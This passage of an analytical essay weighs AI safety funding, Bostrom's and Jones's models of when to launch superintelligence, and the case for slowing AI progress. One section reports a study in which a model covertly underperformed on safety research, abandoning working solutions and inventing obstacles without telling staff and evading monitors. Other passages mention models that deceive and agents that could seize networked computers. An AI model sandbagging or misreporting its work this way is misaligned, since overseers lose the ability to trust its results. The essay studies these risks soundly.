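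The same approach gives a rough target if we assume that each 1 percent increase in spending removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk, and count only American lives over ten years.

| Risk at today's spending | Fall in risk from 1% more spending | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% of its size | about $210 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% of its size | about $33 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01% of its size | about $3 billion |

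The last two rows use Jones's cautious figure of 0.01 percent. On that basis, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should be fairly content with current spending, while someone who puts it at 1 percent should want more than 15 times as much. Markets are unlikely to supply the difference, for the reasons given under the neglectedness argument, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

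Today's spending therefore looks too small to most people who put the risk at 1 percent or more, unless early spending reduces the risk as little as Jones's curve implies, which seems unlikely for a young field. But the first two rows of the table differ by a factor of six only because they make different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk.

For AI companies, a target for computing power may be more useful than one in dollars. In Gan's model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on chosen inputs and aren't forecasts. A more practical finding is that companies lose little by committing a fixed share of their computing power to safety before they know which methods will work, provided the research does not also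 advance capabilities.

### Whether the neglect is ending

The field's funding could soon grow much faster than its staff. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and all seven of its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Early in the year each held an estimated 1.8 percent of the company, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a $1 trillion company. At that value, their shares would add about $100 billion to the pledges if they still held that much. If a third of that went to AI safety over 20 years, it would provide about $1.7 billion a year, nearly as much as all the funders in the earlier table expect to give in 2026. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts.

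The sum is far from certain. The pledges are not legally binding, they cover good causes in general and not just AI safety, new share issues have reduced the founders' stakes, and the share price may fall. The field has lost expected funding once already. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange's founders, greatly increased the money available, and some people left their jobs to start safety projects. The exchange collapsed within months, leaving more people competing for about as much money as before.

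The OpenAI Foundation has a comparable fortune. Its stake of about a quarter of OpenAI was worth around $220 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation. It plans to give $1 billion this year across all causes, less than half a percent of the stake's value.

Donors who became rich from AI companies may also prefer some kinds of safety work to others. Nolan reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Some in that movement expect the new money to pay for technical research that suits the companies, with very little going to campaigns for a halt. Safety funding could then multiply while the work that someone with MIRI's view of the risk considers most urgent still gets little money.

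Advocacy already had few staff in the 2025 count, with about 80 people at organisations classed as advocacy groups, compared with about 600 in technical research. If doubling either group did equal good, one more advocate would be worth seven or eight technical researchers. That assumption is very uncertain, because a clumsy campaign can turn politicians against a cause, and its effects are hard to measure even afterwards. The law is part of the reason for the gap. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants. As a private foundation, it cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. It has also stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning American think tanks and many policy groups outside the United States. Coefficient Giving has estimated that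 the opportunities it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar Good Ventures gives.

Staffing is also uneven within technical research. In 2025, the organisations listed mainly under interpretability had about 120 people, while those listed under AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them, had 11. The true gap is probably smaller, because some staff work outside their organisation's main topic. Even so, numbers like these are more useful than the field's total to someone choosing a career by neglectedness.

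### How fast the field can use more money

Money helps only if someone can find good projects. In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and gave over $140 million that year. Former and current grantmakers say that good proposals waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them. Funders have been hiring, and by summer 2026 the main ones had about 110 AI safety staff, though not all of them evaluate grants. Those 110 people would have to grant an average of about $16 million each to give away the $1.8 billion expected this year.

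Coefficient Giving's experience is some evidence against rapidly diminishing returns. Its technical grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers judged that a dollar achieved about as much as before. If returns were logarithmic, the last dollar of the 2025 budget should have achieved less than a third as much as the last dollar of the 2024 budget. However, good projects may have been waiting for a grantmaker, in which case returns could still diminish rapidly once those projects are funded. The judgement also comes from the people who chose the grants, and the results of most of that research are not yet known.

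Finding researchers takes longer than finding grants. The field has plenty of beginners. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, more than three times the size of the technical field in the 2025 count, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. But organisations lack experienced people to supervise the newcomers, so they hire mainly those who can already work alone. They also struggle to find the senior managers and operations staff that a small research group needs to become a large one. A sudden tenfold increase in grants would probably raise salaries and lower standards before it produced ten times as much research.

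Extra money can be spent faster on computing power than on research leaders, since a company can reassign a data centre in much less time than it takes to train a leader. Someone still has to think of experiments to run, though AI systems may take over more of that work. Many new donors also wait before giving. Americans hold more than $326 billion in donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Over a third of these accounts make no grants in a given year.

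Money and people may therefore stop being neglected at different times. If funding triples while the number of experienced researchers grows by a fifth, an extra dollar will achieve much less than it did in 2025, but an extra research manager could achieve more, because the projects that person makes possible will be easy to fund. This would strengthen the case for working in technical safety research rather than donating to it. For a donor, lobbying groups that foundations cannot easily support may remain neglected for longer.

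## Whose lives count, and what waiting costs

Safety researchers need time as well as money, and delaying superintelligence would give them more time. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. How much those deaths count against a delay depends on whether the aim is to protect people alive today or to secure all the generations that could follow.

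### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an act is good or bad because of what it does to people who exist regardless of the act, so creating extra happy people adds no value. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. The view appeals to many people because, when a possible person is never born, nobody exists to suffer the loss.

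The best-known difficulty for person-affecting views concerns choices that change who is born. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. Having the first child seems to harm nobody, since that child would otherwise never exist, yet many people think the couple should wait. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and according to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, philosophers long considered it the most serious objection to these views. Some defenders hold "narrow" views and accept that the couple may have the first child. Others have developed "wide" views, on which the couple should have the child who will be better off.

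AI policy raises the same problem, because a ten-year delay would change who meets whom and therefore who is born. On a narrow view, a policy that left the people of 2100 with barely good lives might wrong none of them, but on a wide view it could be a serious mistake. The two views differ less about extinction, since neither usually counts the absence of future people as a loss.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

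In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counts every life that could exist in the future and finds that a small gain in safety could justify an enormous delay. "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" reaches a very different result because Bostrom counts only people alive now. The paper leaves the impersonal view, which includes possible future generations, for later work. Bostrom also warns that the results alone do not support any particular policy.

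Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like heart surgery for a patient who could die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability p of killing everyone at once, people can expect to live longer with an immediate launch than with none at all if

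(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. People could also build it later, rather than now or never, so most of the paper is about how long to wait.

### The price of a year's delay

The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified version that ignores the value of the years people live before launch. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if launch happens today, r the fraction by which safety work lowers that risk each year, and h the hazard of waiting, meaning the yearly chance of dying from something else first. Another year of waiting makes catastrophe less likely by r × p. It also carries a chance h of missing the launch, which is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

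r × p > h × (1 − p)

and the best time to launch is when p has fallen to h / (h + r).

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that balances the risks in the same way. Its answer is completely different, though, because Binder's h is the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from causes other than the new system.

Suppose p(doom) is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who counts only existing people, and assumes they have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, gets 2 percent on both sides of the inequality and has no reason to wait. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, gets 2 percent on the left and 0.08 percent on the right. That person should wait about 30 years, until p(doom) is about 1 percent. The two disagree about waiting even though they agree on p(doom) and the pace of safety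 research.

The figure of 2.5 percent comes from Bostrom's model, and it overstates the cost of a short delay. It is the death rate that would give people 40 more years on average if their risk of dying never changed with age. In reality most deaths come in old age, and most people are not old. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that figure, even someone who counts only existing people should wait about ten years. (The exact answer is slightly lower, because their death rate will rise as they age.)

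| What might happen while people wait | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk is now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| An existing person dies, at today's actual rate | 0.8% | 7% | 10 years |
| An existing person dies, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 20% | None |

If the risk were already 1 percent, none of these people would gain from waiting.

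Binder also warned safety researchers that a government that fears losing a war may use a larger h than humanity as a whole should, and so accept a higher risk. Suppose such a government will launch once the risk falls to 20 percent, and a new safety technique cuts the risk from 30 to 15 percent. The government might then launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait. But without the technique, it would have launched a few years later, at 20 percent. The technique therefore does harm only if other countries would have used those years to stop the launch or make it safer.

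### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom's own timing model also counts the years people live before launch, which makes waiting slightly more attractive. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. The next table shows how the best delay changes with the pace of safety progress when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
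|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, quickly enough to be worth waiting for but slowly enough that the work takes years. If safety improves very slowly, a year of waiting adds almost none, and people keep dying in the meantime. If it improves very quickly, the risk soon becomes so small that further waiting gains little.

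Bostrom then considers that some people care less about years in the distant future, even their own. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 40 more years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk of doom at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after launch is twice as good, that threshold rises to 72 percent. People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

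Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the discount rate replaces the first row's equal weighting.

| Assumption | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
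| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow. But a short delay can leave substantial risk. In the last row, people who start with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year would launch after 8.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still about 21 percent. With a delay of 75.8 years, most people alive today would die before superintelligence arrived.

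### When to pause, and for whom

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the following year, before the rate returns to 5 percent and later drops to 2 percent. For someone who puts today's risk at 20 percent, the best pause once the system is ready is about nine months. At 50 percent, it is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends.

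If people in this scenario could also choose how fast to develop the system, they would skip the first five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress near the end, and on developers being willing to pause when they have an extremely valuable system ready to use.

Tests could also change the best launch date. Bostrom models people who don't know the risk at first but learn about it from imperfect tests. They launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years, and in another it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are prepared to act on a bad result.

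The best launch date depends on how long a person can expect to live. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch and would accept any risk up to about 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait four years. Bostrom argues that views which give extra weight to the worst off tend to favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

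The argument would weaken if about 70 years made a full life and further years added little. Bostrom rejects this, and suggests that people who doubt the value of living longer are mostly thinking of the illness and loneliness of old age. Even in those conditions, many people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

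One online commenter worried that people in the model might postpone the launch forever, because each year's population would again choose to wait. This doesn't happen in the basic version, where people launch once the risk falls to a fixed level and every year of safety work brings it closer to that level. But Bostrom thinks the problem could arise in practice if the people who control the decision are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group of them may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

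### Trading survival for wealth or longer lives

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the main prize is wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. It should continue as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States that multiple is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them. With these numbers, they should stop when it reaches ten.

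How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. Economists often assume people are more risk-averse than this. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (log utility has a coefficient of 1), wellbeing can never rise above a fixed limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2 percent.

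A small change in the risk can reverse the decision. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, even people with log utility should never start, because 2 percent times six is 12 percent, more than the 10 percent they would gain.

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and allows AI to halve the ordinary death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

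| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A later summary by Jones gives 33 percent for log utility and 2 percent or less for risk-aversion coefficients of 2 or 3, a little below some of these figures. Risk-averse people would accept only a small risk even for infinite wealth. Longer life is different because people are weighing one chance of dying against another, and the value of staying alive does not fall as they get richer.

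Jones also finds that caring more about the future can increase the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, nearly removing the discount on future lives raises the acceptable risk to about 91 percent, even with a coefficient of 3. In a simpler example without discounting, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. A total utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that gain.

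This seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste" because people in Jones's model must decide once and for all. If they could instead wait ten years and then get the same longer lives at a lower risk, a total utilitarian would lose only ten years' worth of the benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the risk. The forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model to such pauses. A correction to its code in August 2025 fixed an error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

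### Would the same deal be acceptable as a lottery?

Bostrom notes that p could also stand for the expected share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. A commenter on the online version of his paper uses this to attack the simple model. The commenter imagines a lottery that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Each person faces the same odds as in a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, so the two have the same value in the model. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the lottery, because the survivors could rebuild. Yet most people would find the lottery monstrous, and the commenter concludes that they should reject the launch too.

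Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. Bostrom added that going out and killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. This second point weakens the analogy, because much of the horror of the lottery may come from the deliberate killing. The first point is less convincing because, as the commenter points out, the timing models can also favour launching at high risk, such as 32 percent when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year.

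Jones's models also treat the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equally bad. Jones recognises that many people don't, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

Another commenter objects that Bostrom's reasoning would have required earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality. The objection is fair if all years count equally, because a chance of just over one in 35 of living for 1,400 years would then outweigh the certainty of living for 40. At a 3 percent discount rate, however, the chance would have to be at least 56 percent.

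### What people alive today want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts how well and how long people live but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Bostrom expects concern for others to roughly cancel out, because some people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents'. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

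It is unclear how much people care about future generations. One participant in the online discussion cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Another points out that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste.

Even moderate concern for future generations would make the wait much longer. A third commenter recalculated the delays for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to help future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

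Bostrom told critics that the person-affecting view is not the one to adopt "all-things-considered". He said it could be one of several ethical theories given some weight in a "moral parliament", and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each theory implies. Häggström suspects a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed that they might.

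### Doubts about the promised long life

The case for hurrying also depends on superintelligence greatly extending life. If there is only a 10 percent chance that it would, and life expectancy otherwise stays at 40 years, average life expectancy is 176 years and the simple now-or-never threshold is still 77 percent. But this doubt does change how long people should wait. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to almost three years. If superintelligence were certain to add only 20 years, the best delay would be almost 11 years.

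The benefit might also go to very few people. One commenter imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live to age 1,400, which would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours.

Medicine could also progress without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years today. A critic complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change the conclusion considerably.

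Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This would be another reason to place any pause as late as possible. Critics also mention cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks existing techniques have some chance of working, but very few people use them.

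### Who may accept the risk

In Bostrom's analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Häggström argues that at least a solid majority of the world's people should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but when a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that analyzing the trade-offs can inform whoever ends up making the decision, and that the real process is unlikely to be fully legitimate in any case.

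That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but surgery risks only the patient's life, whereas a launch would also endanger people who had refused. A majority vote would not completely solve this, and if the majority chose to wait, some people who wanted to go ahead would die because of the delay.

Who decides matters because attitudes to risk vary so much. By Jones's reasoning, people in poor countries have more to gain from rapid growth than people in rich ones and might accept larger gambles. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. In Jones's second model, a founder with nearly log utility would accept a 35 percent chance of human extinction for fast growth, while a customer with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3 would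 accept no more than 1.9 percent.

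## Whether slowing capabilities makes AI safer

Someone who accepts the utilitarian, neglectedness or high-p(doom) argument has a reason to want less risk from AI. That isn't enough to justify slowing capability research, because none of the three arguments is about how the pace of research affects the risk. Slower progress lowers the probability of catastrophe if people use the extra time to make AI safer, but raises it if the time mostly helps less careful developers catch up.

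Carlsmith considers both possibilities in an essay on capability restraint. Restraint could help because safety work takes time. If making the next generation of AI safe takes two years and competition allows only one, developers will build systems they don't know how to control. He thinks anyone who accepts that this could happen but opposes every form of restraint has, in effect, no plan for surviving it. He is much less sure that governments and companies can slow down without causing other harm.

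### What extra time could buy

The value of a slowdown depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for using that time. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can observe these failures and test remedies. Amodei believes that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

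Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. From about the summer, progress sped up sharply because AI systems had begun to contribute so much to building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident then convinced him that a group of agents more capable than the ones involved, but no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet.

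Amodei's argument about 2023 is strongest for experiments on the models themselves. People could have used the time in other ways, such as preparing for a slowdown they might need later. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander estimates that the technology to monitor data centres under an international agreement would take one or two years to get ready. A government that starts preparing it only when models are clearly dangerous would have to wait that long.

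Developers can also use extra time to improve security. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the developer's monitoring and safeguards no longer protect anyone. Amodei counts another benefit of going slower, which is that voters and legislatures get the time they need to decide how they want people to use the technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment and want smarter researchers to try. Carlsmith expects most forms of this approach to take more than a decade, since the enhanced people would still have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Copying human minds into computers would remove that limit, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on copying minds.

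### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI systems can do safety research, stronger models might speed it up, and slowing capabilities would delay the best researchers available. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that automated researchers need time too. If AI agents speed up safety and capability research equally, the next dangerous system also arrives sooner, so safety research doesn't catch up with capabilities.

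There is good evidence that AI can help with some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents act as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents worked on small open models and reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

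People already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that scored well. This helps with an important part of safety research, but it helps less with a model that hides its aims. Researchers have no reliable way to measure that, and a method that seems to work may only have taught the model to hide its aims better.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a more worrying problem. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave up on solutions that were working, or made up obstacles, without telling the staff who had assigned the research. On similar coding tasks, the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as capability research, but about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

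The shortfall coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The concealment is the greater problem because the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. A team that receives a poor result may wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work.

If the gap of 10 to 16 held for research in general, equal numbers of agents would do three-eighths less safety work than capability work. Nobody has shown that the gap is that general, and developers may be able to close it. But it grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so stronger models will not necessarily be more reliable assistants.

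Both findings favour using AI for safety research while leaving people time to check the results. They support rapid progress only up to systems that are useful for safety and still easy to contain. After that point, a delay could do more for safety than the same delay today, because researchers using AI would get far more done each month. This advantage disappears if people cannot tell whether the research is sound.

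### Rivals who continue

The most common objection to a slowdown is that rivals will not join it, as in the title of Leavy's (2026) UnHerd article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares part of this concern and wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China while democracies coordinate among themselves. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, the United States may not be able to control it either.

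Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a "stag hunt", a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent and leads to a world it prefers. If it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

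Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose a world led by one's own country has a value of 1, a world led by the rival has a value of x, and a shared outcome falls halfway between them. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 50 percent of 1, and waiting is worth 90 percent of (1 + x) / 2. Waiting is therefore better if

0.9 × (1 + x) / 2 > 0.5, which means x > 0.11

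A government should break the agreement only if it considers a world led by its rival less than about a ninth as good as one it leads itself. In the earlier race model, that means an enmity above 0.89. Cooperation is still hard, because one side may not believe in the danger or may suspect the other of cheating. But a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat may cause the race it predicts.

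A country or company that cannot get an agreement can still slow down alone until its rivals have almost caught up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads are shorter than the one or two years he hopes to gain, so unless export controls lengthen the lead over China, even his goal seems to require some Chinese cooperation.

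### Hidden projects and a later jump

A country might sign an agreement and continue in secret. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need huge amounts of power and specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Better algorithms are easier to hide, and they reduce the need for chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers stop and a secret project keeps improving its algorithms at this rate, it catches up after

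halving time × log₂(leaders' computing power / secret project's computing power)

| Secret project's computing power, compared with the leaders' | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Algorithmic progress would probably be slower in a small project, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. It could be faster if AI systems did the research. Carlsmith concludes that controls on chips could probably make a pause of a few years reasonably secure, but that secret research on algorithms may rule out a pause lasting decades. Governments could watch researchers more closely, but surveillance strict enough to find every secret project would itself be frightening.

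Even if nobody cheats, a pause can end in a sudden jump in capabilities, because chips and better algorithms build up in the meantime. Researchers call this build-up an "overhang". Suppose a pause lasts three years, the supply of AI chips doubles every year, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. When the pause ends, developers could immediately train with the equivalent of about 180 times as much computing power as before. Society would have to adapt to several years' progress at once, and safety methods tested on the old models might fail on the new ones.

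Carlsmith would prefer continuing controls to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving to the next. Within one country, this could work much like aviation, where a regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such domestic rules.

The same approach is harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American system is safe, an international inspector might have to see its most valuable algorithms, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspector to pass them on. The countries could share everything, but then the leader would give up its advantage and the shared work would speed up secret projects. They could also merge their work into one project, or let one dominant country enforce the rules, but either option would give very few people enormous power.

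That danger matters most to people who accept the utilitarian argument, since a permanent global tyranny could destroy most of the future's value. Carlsmith considers concentration of power one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good. But uncontrolled competition could also leave one company or government dominant, and a slower pace would give societies time to prevent that. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian countries, and thinks discussions of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

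### What Anthropic has slowed

Anthropic has started to act on Amodei's argument. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

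Nolan also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no planned end date. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Separately, Fortune (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April, and that Anthropic had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

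Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring all leading developers to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop a chain in which each model builds the next before people understand it.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes detailed forecasts of AI development, has modelled how much time these measures would gain, and Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The waiting-period estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every improved model throughout the period of rapid progress.

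| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve algorithms and existing models, and use what they learn when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the figures are very uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Both could be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous systems arrive.

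The change in staffing probably matters more than the delay. If each extra year of safety work lowers the risk by a tenth, as in some of the earlier examples, a delay of two or three days lowers it by less than 0.1 percent. If Anthropic moves about 150 people into a technical safety field of almost 900, the odds of catastrophe fall by about 1.5 percent, using the log-odds formula with b = 0.1. That is roughly 20 times the effect of the delay. Some of these people will work on security instead of research, and newcomers may achieve less than experienced staff, but they would still contribute more than the delay if they were only a tenth as effective.

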